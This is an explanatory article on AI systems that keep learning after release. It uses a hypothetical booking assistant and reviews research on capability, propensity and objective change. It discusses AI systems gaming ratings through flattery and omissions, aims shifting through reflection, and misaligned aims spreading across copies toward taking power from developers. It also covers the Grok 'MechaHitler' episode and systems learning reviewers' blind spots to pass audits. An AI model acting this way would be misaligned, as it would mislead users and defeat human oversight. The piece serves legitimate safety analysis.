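# Learning After Deployment as a Risk Factor in AI Systems, and Learning Beyond the Intended Domain

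## What it means for an AI system to keep learning after release

Learning after deployment, also called continual learning or online learning, is any lasting change in an AI system caused by its experience in use. Developers usually finish training a system before testing it, then release the version they tested. A system that keeps learning after release may acquire abilities or habits that no tester saw, so AI safety researchers treat continued learning as a possible source of risk. They disagree about how large the risk is and where it comes from. Some emphasize that the changes happen after testing, while others focus on what the system learns, since a system that learns how people think can mislead the people who check it.

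### The usual life cycle

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a number, called a *weight*, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time over many examples until the network responds usefully. The finished weights then determine how the network responds to anything a user types. Language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, work this way.

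The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the standard cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once the developer freezes the weights, conversations with users do not change them. Developers release new versions, often after collecting feedback on the old one, but they train and test each new version before users get it. When a government institute checks whether a model will help write malware, it therefore tests the same model that customers will use, and its findings hold until the next version.

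### A booking assistant that learns from ratings

Suppose a travel company builds an assistant that books flights. A customer tells the assistant where and when she wants to travel. It searches for fares, proposes an itinerary and buys the ticket, and she then rates the service from one to five stars. The assistant's *intended domain* consists of the facts and skills its makers want it to learn for its task, which here are fares, routes and how to use booking tools.

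When users rate an assistant's replies, a company that follows the usual cycle stores the ratings in a database and may use them to shape next year's version. If the assistant instead learns in use, a program adjusts its weights each night, based on that day's conversations, to make replies like those that earned five stars more likely. After six months, the company is running an assistant that its testers never examined, although nobody decided to release a new one.

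The star rating here is the *training signal*, the score or feedback that learning pushes a system to increase. In *reinforcement learning*, the method used here, the system produces varied responses, partly at random, and each receives a score. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more common and low-scoring ones less common. Nobody has to supply the right answer in advance, which is useful when nobody knows it, but what the system learns then depends on the score.

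Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, discuss a tool that suggests edits to programmers as they type. Suppose the tool's reward is 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when it shows none. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. A tool that maximises its reward will therefore show only suggestions with a better than 25% chance of acceptance, though no line of its code contains that rule. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain presume that the weights come to hold some internal estimate of whether the programmer will accept, and they leave it to the training to produce one.

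That estimate concerns a person as well as a piece of code, so it is a modest case of a *human model*, meaning whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or overlook. A more detailed model could earn the booking assistant higher ratings. Customers may give more stars when the assistant agrees with their first idea, or when it asks for a rating just after showing the low fare and before showing the baggage fee. Knowledge of what makes customers give high ratings lies outside the intended domain, but the signal rewards it because a star earned by flattery counts the same as a star earned by finding the right flight.

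The assistant can also change the ratings it later learns from. If its manner drives away customers who prefer blunt answers, the remaining ratings come from people who like to hear pleasant things, and the next round of learning is based on their tastes. This is *self-caused data shift* (auto-induced distributional shift in the technical literature), a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs.

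### Where the learning is kept

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels of learning by where the change occurs.

*Learning within a session* changes nothing permanent. A language model takes in the whole conversation so far before each reply, so a customer who mentions that she cannot manage stairs will get suitable suggestions from then on. The information is gone when she closes the window. Models can now take in far more text at once than they used to, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* puts the limit of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 25 novels. Even so, a change that ends with the session is lasting only in a loose sense.

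*Learning through stored notes* outlasts the session. The system saves notes or files outside its weights, in a *memory store*, and reads them again later. After a one-star review that complains of a night flight, the booking assistant might record that this customer wants daytime departures. Such notes can also carry general lessons from one user to another. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) includes instructions for a model to review the record of a finished task and extract at most three short notes, which must leave out names and specific values so that they apply to similar tasks.

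*Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, from the data company Snowflake, demonstrates the whole loop with a sales assistant that, like the booking assistant, learns from users' complaints. A user asks how many orders came in during 2025, and the assistant answers 11,450 instead of the correct 10,891 because it has counted test orders. The user clicks thumbs-down and comments that the count looks too high. A language model then drafts a diagnosis, an employee who knows the business confirms that test orders do not count, and the system stores the lesson without changing the model's weights. When a different user asks about the first half of 2026, the assistant finds the lesson and gives the correct answer, 5,451. Without the lesson, it would have answered 5,734.

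The booking assistant's nightly adjustment is an example of *learning through changed weights*. It leaves no note that anyone could read or delete. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative emphasizes that a company can remove a harmful document from a store, but nobody yet knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. For this reason, the Initiative reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to weights, while Pacchiardi and colleagues use it for all three levels. The claim that today's chat assistants do not learn from their users therefore means different things depending on which definition the writer uses.

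Some designs combine these levels or fall between them. Google's Titans, as Transformer describes it, attaches a small memory network to a large frozen one, and only the small network adjusts its weights when it receives unexpected input. Low-rank adaptation, a popular technique that takes little compute, adds a small set of trainable weights to a fixed model. How far an update can move a system from its tested version and whether people can read the update matter as much for safety as the level does.

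In the strict sense, a *frozen system* keeps the same weights and stored information while people use it. Many products that developers call frozen have fixed weights but a growing memory store, so they meet only half of that definition.

### Capability, propensity and objective

Learning can change a system's capability, propensities and objective, and a test for one may miss changes in the others. *Capability* is what a system can do when it tries. *Propensity* is what it tends to do when it could act in different ways, such as refusing, flattering or lying. Its *objective* is what its behaviour is organised to bring about, which may differ from the training signal and from what its makers intended.

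Suppose that after thousands of bookings, a travel-booking assistant learns to combine two separate tickets into a cheaper trip. Its capability has grown, and a tester who asks for such a trip will find out. Now suppose that at release the assistant warned every customer about a 40-minute connection in Frankfurt, but the warnings lowered its ratings, and six months later it mentions the tight connection only to customers who ask. Its propensity has changed but its capability has not. It still answers a direct question correctly, so a test of its knowledge of airports would not reveal the change.

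The assistant's objective is harder to identify than its training signal, which anyone with access to the company's code can see. The company wanted good trips at fair prices, but the training signal is star ratings. The assistant might be pursuing either of these, or something that merely accompanied high ratings during learning, such as a completed purchase. All three usually lead to the same booking, but they can lead to different advice when the customer would do best to wait a week for the fare to drop, or to take the train. Finding the objective requires someone to think of cases like these.

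Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system at any moment by its behavioural profile, a list of its capabilities and propensities, and treat use as a path from one profile to another. The usual tests examine the profile at the start of that path.

### Why developers want it, and what stands in the way

Frozen systems go out of date. A coding model that finished training in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake in a company's code however often the programmers correct it. The booking assistant would keep recommending a route that the airline dropped last spring. Transformer adds that updating a model properly is expensive, because the developer has to retrain it on everything it already learned together with the new material. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the inability to learn on the job was a major bottleneck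 to general intelligence. Others, including Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought this was exaggerated. Lambert expected larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method.

The main technical obstacle is forgetting. A neural network's knowledge is spread over the same weights, so an adjustment that teaches it something new can overwrite something old. If the booking assistant learned from beach holidays all summer, by September it might be unable to plan the multi-city business trips it handled well at release. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting* because the loss can be sudden and nearly complete. They first saw it more than 35 years ago in tiny networks, and according to Transformer there is some evidence that the effect is worse in larger language models. The human brain seems to avoid the problem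 by storing new memories quickly and fairly separately in the hippocampus, while the neocortex adjusts slowly.

Engineers can partly limit forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new, or by confining changes to a small added layer, which works for minor updates but fails for large ones. Factories are a good test of the problem because they change their products while the old ones stay in production. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines models at Bosch that forecast when machines will need maintenance, using data from 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at those still running, and the machines produced too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Methods designed to limit forgetting lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to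 the alternatives, which included plain retraining on new data and a separate model for each configuration. A general-purpose assistant, however, lacks a maintenance model's narrow task and clear measure of failure.

With language models the results are more mixed. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, and trained existing models on them. One language model wrote practice articles, questions and sample answers, and another learned from these. Google's Gemma 3 then answered 79% of questions correctly, against 54% with a competing method. The retrained models sometimes did worse on exact figures, such as the wind speed in an invented hurricane, and looking these up in an outside database still worked better. The researchers favour combining retraining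 with lookup, which suggests that AI systems will keep using stored notes even if the problem of forgetting is solved.

### Practice in late 2026

The largest developers still appear to freeze the weights of their main models before release. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and was some way off. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas had predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026, but as of early December, no leading laboratory is known to have announced that conversations with users directly change its main model's weights.

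Users instead encounter memory features, which work through stored notes. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT retains details about its users and what they look up, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback.

The clearest exception among released products is the programming tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions into scores, uses them to adjust the weights of its Composer model, and releases a new version as often as every five hours after automatic tests. Daily Dose of Data Science, a training site for engineers, dates the announcement to March 2026. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed it Grok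 Build on 30 November. It is unclear whether the retraining has continued under SpaceX.

Cursor's method is still a cycle of training, freezing, testing and release. It differs from other companies' periodic retraining in degree, taking hours instead of months, and in drawing its training signal directly from people at work. A booking assistant retrained once a year on star ratings could learn the same things about customers as one that learned every night from the same ratings, but the company would have more time to notice what it had learned.

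Several young companies now sell other businesses AI systems that keep learning in use. Trajectory, which raised $45 million in November 2026, retrains openly available models on feedback from its customers' own applications, and its clients include the legal AI company Harvey, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. In the same month, *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the launch of Noeri, a more ambitious venture. Noeri's systems analyse their own errors, rewrite their instructions, change the order in which they call tools and, where necessary, retrain some of their component models. People at the customer company approve the changes. Inc. Russia noted that Noeri had not disclosed its revenue, number of paying customers or the results of any installation.

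Engram (2026) takes an approach between keeping notes and changing a model's weights. It trains a compact memory for each customer that keeps improving with use. The company is testing its models within Microsoft 365, and claims that they match or outperform the leading models while processing as little as a hundredth as much text.

AI systems that edit their own weights are still experimental. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities. Researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights a copy of those weights, graded mathematics problems and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. In its best session, the model's edits raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edits or made edits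 that broke them. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The researchers want a person to approve each model produced this way.

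## The case that continued learning can change a system's aims and abilities

Unlike the model in the Illinois experiment, a product that learned in use would keep its changes and build on them. The fullest argument that such learning is dangerous appears in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers publish. LLM agents are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes how ordinary use might still change the aims of a system that its developer trained reasonably well and that passed its tests.

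Proponents describe three routes by which continued learning could change a system's aims. The demands of its job may retrain the system, the system may revise its aims while reasoning about them, and an aim that arises in one copy may spread to others. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if their aims are bad, has argued for the third route in most detail. Stephanie Chan raised the general concern at the machine-learning conference ICML, warning in her talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many alignment and evaluation techniques assume a single model that stays the same. Gains in ability need separate treatment because a system can become more dangerous by learning a new skill even if its aims don't change.

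### Work as another round of training

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to make it useful and well behaved, a stage called *post-training*. The developer chooses the training tasks with some care and can remove or rewrite any that turn out to reward cheating. The developer can also include enough examples of good conduct that the rest of the material does not outweigh them.

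Nobody makes that selection for a system that learns in use. Customers bring whatever work they have, and the training signal is success at that work. The sequence describes this as a new phase of post-training with a different target, and for a capable agent it could be the longest phase. It predicts that the agent will become more like whatever kind of agent scores well on the job. That would be harmless in many jobs, but the sequence considers harm plausible in several.

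They compare such systems with people. Employees whose firms reward billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time. Sales staff and negotiators often get better at manipulating others, and people who earn their living from clicks may come to favour what grabs attention over what is true. People can change in these ways without deciding to become dishonest. A lawyer rounds up the time for one phone call, nothing happens, and the lawyer rounds up the next one without thinking. The booking assistant that stopped mentioning the tight connection in Frankfurt changed in a similar way.

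The comparison is suggestive but inexact. A lawyer has a life outside the firm and other people's opinions to worry about, and most lawyers who pad their hours do not become liars at home. The booking assistant has no such outside influences, and the nightly update adjusts the same weights that it uses for everything else. But the assistant is also easier to monitor, because a company can read all of its conversations, which a law firm cannot do with its staff.

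The sequence's example from an existing system involves homework. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training a personal assistant on its user's reactions. After each reply, a second model reads the user's next message and scores the reply +1, −1 or 0, so a complaint counts against it. If the message contains a usable correction, the second model also turns it into a short hint, and training pushes the assistant towards what it would have written if it had seen the hint. Training updates the assistant's weights after every 16 samples.

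One of the test users, played by a larger language model, was a student who gave the assistant maths problems and did not want to appear to rely on AI. The student's opening message never mentioned this wish, but the student asked for revisions whenever a reply had AI-like formatting (bold text, numbered lists or a boxed final answer). Wang and colleagues considered training complete once the assistant met the wish in its first reply in three consecutive sessions. This took 19.2 sessions on average when the student was the only user, and 11.6 when the same model was also learning to serve a teaching assistant who graded the homework and a teacher who wrote comments on it.

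The sequence describes this as only "arguably" a case of bad incentives, and that caution is right. The assistant learned to leave out bold type and boxed answers. The experiment doesn't show that it learned anything about deceiving teachers, or that it behaved worse on other tasks. It is better evidence of how little such a change requires. Fewer than twenty sessions of ordinary complaints instilled a habit that the user wanted for concealment, and no engineer had to intend it. Mem0 and Cognee, two products that store notes and leave the weights unchanged, reached the same point in 13 to 16 sessions, so this particular pressure affects notes as well as weights.

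It is harder to predict whether a habit of this kind will stay small. Researchers do not understand well how language models generalise from their training, and in some experiments, which a later section examines, training on one narrow fault led to bad behaviour in unrelated settings. The writers are also concerned about long tasks. Much paid work runs for weeks, and scoring an agent only at the end of a long project rewards it for planning towards distant results. They suspect that this would push agents towards judging each step purely by its consequences, which could easily extend to judging lies that way.

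*Character training*, in which a developer trains an assistant to keep consistent values across situations, is the main thing that might keep a system stable. The writers are cautiously optimistic that it will improve, and they suggest that a company could repeat a little of it before each daily release, following the example of Cursor's rapid retraining. Their optimism is about future methods, and a later post in the series, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, describes a character that holds up when someone retrains the weights directly as an advance researchers have yet to make.

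### Reflection, and conclusions that last

An agent's aims might also change because the agent reasons about them. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo names and describes one version of this process, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and gives an answer where they conflict.

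Ngo compares systematization with physics, where general relativity absorbed Newton's mechanics as a special case. But a new physical theory has to fit the data, while a new value has to fit only the values and goals that the agent already holds. Ngo calls the pull towards keeping those *conservatism*, so systematization is a trade-off between conservatism and simplicity. Utilitarians give simplicity unusual weight, which leads them to accept conclusions that most people find repugnant. An agent that did the same could end up with values very different from those it started with.

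Suppose training has left a system with several modest values, some good and some acquired because people rewarded them by mistake. One of Ngo's examples of a mistakenly rewarded value is appearing trustworthy when the trust is undeserved. A system that valued this and emotional connections with people might bring both under "gaining influence over humans". Curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might merge into "gaining power over the world". Before the merger, the undesirable values affect behavior rarely and in small matters, because the good ones outweigh them. Afterwards, a single broad aim guides most of the system's behavior. Ngo also gives benign cases, such as obedience and human morality, which might combine into an aim of doing what the person would have wanted under ideal conditions. He worries that nobody can easily predict which kind of aim will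 emerge, or detect it afterwards.

Ngo wrote about advanced AI in general, but one of his points applies directly to learning after release. New situations may trigger systematization, so a system might finish training without undergoing it. He compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning the election. Tests before release would find no deception in such a system, because its aims would not yet have changed.

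The sequence acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its view that agents will reflect on their aims. An agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and developers may deliberately build agents that do not question instructions. The sequence replies that working out how to do something probably sometimes involves asking whether an intermediate step is worth doing, so even an agent trained purely for competence is likely to have the habit of questioning goals.

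They concede that it is less obvious whether this questioning would climb to the highest aims, such as why the agent should follow its operator's instructions in the first place. They list circumstances that might take it there:

- An agent that is supposed to be helpful, harmless and honest will sometimes find these in conflict, and might settle the matter by ranking one above the others for good.
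- Developers may ask for such reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that sets out the values the company trains for, expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them.
- An agent may face decisions on which people have no settled preferences, so that it has to reason about what they would want.
- A change in beliefs can unsettle values that depended on the old ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that no sharp boundary separates a person's future self from other people, and inferred that caring greatly about one's own future while ignoring everyone else's makes no sense. A model that valued conscious welfare, and then came to believe that consciousness does not exist, might go on valuing the everyday idea of consciousness, as people who hold that belief often do. It might also attach its concern to something else, or conclude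 that nothing has value.

Only conflicts between aims come up every day, and an agent can settle each one as it arises, as people usually do, which is easier than building a new hierarchy of aims. Ngo expects AI systems to systematize less than people, who do it mostly in morality. Hardly anyone feels a need to unify their tastes in food. He also argues that artificial networks have more room and more data than brains, and so have less need to simplify. And he describes an opposite process, *value concretization*, in which a broad aim shrinks to the narrower one that training exercises. A system that at first valued resources in general, and then trained only where money was available, might end up valuing only money. By the same logic, steady work at an ordinary job could wear away a grand aim that seldom affects what the system does.

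Continued learning matters to this argument chiefly because it makes conclusions last. If a language model without memory reasons its way to an odd view of its purpose, that view disappears when the chat ends, but an agent with a memory store can save it. Suppose the booking assistant, while weighing honesty against a nervous customer's comfort, concludes that its real purpose is to keep travellers calm. If it saves that as a lesson, every later booking starts from that view, and the next hard case may take the view further. The case that any of this will happen in a language model still rests on analogy with people and philosophers, and is the most speculative part of the sequence's argument. The claim about persistence is much firmer, since products already store what their models conclude.

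### From one copy to the rest

A popular assistant runs as many thousands of copies at once. When the weights are frozen and nothing is stored, the copies can influence one another only indirectly. The sequence cites Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which describes chatbot characters that persuaded users to call them up in many conversations, pass on the prompts that produce them, and post descriptions of them online. Those characters needed people to spread them, but copies that share notes can influence one another directly. Claude Code, for example, can divide a job among several helpers that all read the same file of instructions and notes. The sequence predicts that agents that learn on the job will routinely share memory or weight updates, because it would be wasteful for each copy to learn every lesson alone.

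Lessons about airlines would spread this way, and aims might too. Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some aims have an advantage in spreading. A copy that aims only to finish a booking has no reason to care what other copies pursue, but a copy with an aim that would take years and a great deal of help has a reason to make later copies share it. Aims of the second kind are therefore more likely to be passed on than their rarity would suggest, and Mallen thinks many of them are dangerous.

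Small differences in the rate of copying compound quickly. Suppose an ordinary note leads, on average, to 0.9 similar notes in the next round of work, while a note that encourages its own copying leads to 1.1. After 50 rounds, a thousand ordinary notes have dwindled to about five, and a single note of the second kind has become about 117. These figures are invented, but they show why Mallen can grant that a bad aim is rare at release and still worry about it. In his words, the process takes "an initially rare disposition and makes it more common or potent".

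Mallen gives the example of a system that, in some contexts, objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually acts on this in trivial ways, but it occasionally leaves a prominent note in a memory store that people cannot read, and the note inclines later copies to do more about the objection. After many rounds, the concern might become strong and long-term enough to motivate the system to try to take power from the developer. Mallen says this motive might even be justified, though that would not make the outcome safe.

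Mallen made a stronger claim in spring 2026, in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. He considers the spread of misalignment during use the most plausible way, in the near future, for an AI system to become consistently hostile to its developers. The better-known worry is that a system acquires a bad aim in training and hides it, but this would take great skill, because the system must get through nearly all of its tests and further training without revealing the aim. A system that acquires the aim after release has nothing to hide during those tests. He adds that some aims may arise only when an agent receives an ambitious real task with real resources, which is hard to imitate in testing.

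The advantage depends on a copy having a way to pass on its conclusions. Mallen notes that learning from people's ratings may not provide this, since the raters decide which behaviour the update strengthens, and a copy could smuggle a message through only by deliberately acting to influence its ratings. The booking assistant's nightly adjustment is therefore exposed to the pressures of the job but much less to this kind of spread, while a shared notebook that the copies write for themselves is exposed to both.

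According to the sequence, the routes are likely to feed into one another. An agent might pick up a bad tendency from its work, turn it into a coherent long-term aim through reflection, and pass that aim to other copies of itself.

### Grok and "MechaHitler"

When Mallen first made the argument in 2025, he called it speculative and knew of no clear example. By spring 2026 he was citing Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, as an example of a chance trait that spread during use. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

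xAI's own explanation fits that description only in part. The company's apology, which *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, blamed an update to the code around the bot and described this as independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, outdated code made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. Willison (2025), a weblog by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces a longer statement from Grok's account. xAI's engineers had experimented with the bot's instructions and found three lines to blame. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforced whatever earlier users in a thread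 had started, hate speech included.

According to this account, no weights changed and Grok stored nothing. People wrote the instructions that altered its behaviour, and Grok's replies echoed users' posts within single threads.

The next incident is closer to Mallen's mechanism. On 15 July, in a statement that Willison also quotes, xAI reported that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the viral joke about MechaHitler, and answered with that. Grok's output from one week had become its input the next, a small data shift that the system caused itself without any learning in the weights. xAI responded by instructing the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

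The Grok episode is weak evidence that aims can spread. Users who found a nickname funny or appalling spread it, but the name served no aim of Grok's, and it drew so much attention that xAI was investigating the same morning. The episode does show that a model's behaviour can reach later sessions through public text, without a memory feature and without anyone planning it. It also shows that testing the model alone can miss such faults, since this one lay in the surrounding instructions and in what other people had written.

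Mallen still thought the spread of dangerous aims "quite unlikely" in the models of spring 2026 because they were too unreliable, too poor at acting unnoticed and too weak at long-term planning. Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Mythos model, which he praises as the only such report to discuss the danger explicitly, relied on the same limitations, and he largely agreed with it. But he expected models to overcome these limitations soon, so developers cannot assume that his assessment will hold for stronger ones.

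Another objection would still apply if that barrier were removed. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argued that training selects for behaviour much more strongly than the survival of text notes does, so if training has not produced power-seeking aims, the spread of notes is unlikely to. The commenter expected notes to spread whatever behaviour training already encouraged, such as careless work and cheating on tasks, and expected fast-spreading notes to crowd out those with a distant payoff. The commenter also doubted that any note could turn a current model into a schemer while its weights stay fixed, even if someone searched hard for one.

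Mallen replied that he expects dangerous aims to arise from a particular ambitious task or from reflection, and then to persist because they motivate the system to preserve them, not because they are simple or common. He also thinks a system will more naturally think ahead in deployment, where its project continues and later versions of itself will carry the project on or spoil it, whereas almost nothing it does in training has effects beyond the exercise. He agreed that clean training lowers the risk from deployment, but he still thinks that risk is at least as large as the risk from training itself.

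The commenter accepted the point about thinking ahead but still held that schemes are unlikely to take hold through plain text, while allowing that other forms of memory might be worse. For the notes that products use today, the commenter has the stronger argument. Sloppy habits are more likely to spread through them, and no one has yet reported a case of a scheme taking hold that way. But the argument depends on the weights staying fixed, so it would no longer hold if systems shared weight updates.

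### New abilities

The evidence that learning can add abilities is experimental and much stronger. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained models to write their own study material, which they compare to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam to make them easier to learn from. Their method, SEAL, has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the model receives new information, writes training data based on it, and has its weights slightly updated on that data. In the outer loop, the updated model takes a test, and reinforcement learning trains it to write more of the kinds of material that raised its score, so it gets better at teaching itself over time.

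One experiment tested a model with about a billion weights on visual puzzles from ARC, a benchmark of abstract reasoning in which a few worked examples imply a rule. The model chose how to create more examples, such as by rotating or flipping the originals, and set details of its own training, such as the number of passes through the data. When it only read the examples, it solved none of the test puzzles. When it chose its own training, 20% of its attempts were correct before it had practiced making these choices, and 72.5% were correct afterward. The best settings that people had devised reached 100%.

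A 2026 column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, correctly reports that the model went from solving no puzzles to solving more than 70%. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, so the 72.5% score was 29 successes in 40 attempts. Zweiger and colleagues had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with ideal training, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to find training that works for it on problems of that kind.

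The other experiment tested how well a model with seven billion weights retained facts from short passages. Zweiger and colleagues compared different ways of training the model on the passages, both one at a time and 200 together, by having it answer questions without access to the text.

| Study material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
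| The passage and the model's own notes, without practice at writing them | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

It learned almost nothing from reading the passage alone. It beat GPT-4.1's notes by less than a point on single passages but by more than four points in the larger test.

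SEAL is still far from a product that improves itself without help. When the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined. Testing a single piece of self-written material took 30 to 45 seconds of computing. The method also needs questions with known answers for every passage. A deployed booking assistant would not have these and would have to rely on its flawed star ratings instead. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-modification could in principle be any program, but that in both studies the model writes only data and settings, while people set the procedure that applies them. Within those limits, the models still acquired abilities they had lacked, and a test of the starting weights would have shown a score of zero on the puzzles.

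The Mint column, by a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, gives hypothetical examples of what this could mean at work. A model that learned from every opinion and correction at a law firm might become exceptional at spotting loopholes, which would help criminals as well as clients. One that learned in a hospital might know which treatments could kill without detection. Expert knowledge ordinarily has both helpful and harmful uses, and the employer in each case would have wanted the model to learn. The columnist also warns that a model may forget its safety guardrails as its weights change. SEAL's gradual loss of earlier passages makes that plausible, although its experiments measured the recall of facts and did not test whether safe behaviour survived.

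Continued learning would also weaken one of the few ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, which is to filter it from the text on which the model first trains. The sequence cites O'Brien and colleagues, who found in 2025 that filtering was the strongest available defence against people who retrain a model to misuse it. A frozen model with a web browser can still look up what the filter removed, but it can absorb only so much in one session. A model that keeps what it reads could assemble the missing knowledge over months. A hostile user could also feed it the material one item at a time, and a filter that would catch the whole collection might let each piece through. An agent could also retain any descriptions it comes across of how its developer monitors it.

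## The case that learning about people matters more than learning the task

An agent that retains a description of how its developer monitors it has learned something about people. Some researchers think that what a system learns matters more than when it learns it. On this view, a booking assistant could spend a year getting better at fares and routes without becoming much more dangerous, while an assistant that could predict what its testers overlook would be a problem even if its weights never changed again.

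The main source for this view is Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay about how to design artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very capable AI. They do not discuss learning after release, but their argument applies to it because the argument depends on what a system has learned about the people who judge it, not on when it learned it.

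Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it. Approval is one such procedure, and people usually give it quickly, with limited information, and are sometimes wrong. A system that learns from approval learns a model of that procedure, and the model will predict an official's approval just as accurately when she signs off on something she would later regret.

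### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AGI that designs the mass transit system of a new city. Its builders are not certain it is safe, so they run it in isolation on data for a made-up city, then for stranger ones, and it returns sensible designs with supporting arguments and metrics. Whether they should trust it with the real city depends partly on whether it has a model of people. If it doesn't, a design that looks good to the engineers probably looks good because it is good, but if it does, the design may look good partly because of what the system has learned about engineers.

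An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the system produces 1,000 designs, of which one in ten is good, and reviewers pass 95% of the good ones. If the system hasn't learned which faults reviewers miss, they wrongly pass 5% of the bad designs. If it has, its bad designs tend to have those faults, and reviewers pass 60% of them.

| | System knows nothing about the reviewers | System has learned what the reviewers miss |
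|---|---|---|
| Good designs that pass (out of 100) | 95 | 95 |
| Bad designs that pass (out of 900) | 45 | 540 |
| All designs that pass | 140 | 635 |
| Chance that a design that passed is good | 68% | 15% |

The reviewers are equally careful in both cases and the share of good designs is the same, but a pass is weaker evidence when the system has learned the reviewers' blind spots. A pass multiplies the odds that a design is good by the pass rate for good designs divided by the pass rate for bad ones. The odds before review are 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. When the system knows nothing about the reviewers, the multiplier is 95 ÷ 5 = 19, which gives odds of 19 to 9, or 68%. When it has learned their blind spots, the multiplier is 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, which raises the chance to only about 15%.

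A manager who watched only the pass rate would see it climb from 14% to 63.5% and might conclude that the designs had improved. Adding a second reviewer may not help either. If two reviewers make independent mistakes at the 5% rate, a design that passes both has a 98% chance of being good. But if the pass rate has risen to 63.5% and the second reviewer passes every bad design the first let through, a design that passes both still has only about a 14% chance of being good.

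Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the audit losing its independence from the system being audited. They compare it to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. The student's score still reflects some knowledge of the subject, but becomes a less reliable measure of that knowledge as it rises.

Knowledge of the judges skews the result towards what looks good rather than what is good, because the check relies on human judgement. If the builders could measure transit quality without relying on anyone's opinion, knowing people's opinions would give the system no advantage. The booking assistant's owners can measure some things this way, such as whether the traveller caught her connection, but a star rating depends on her opinion.

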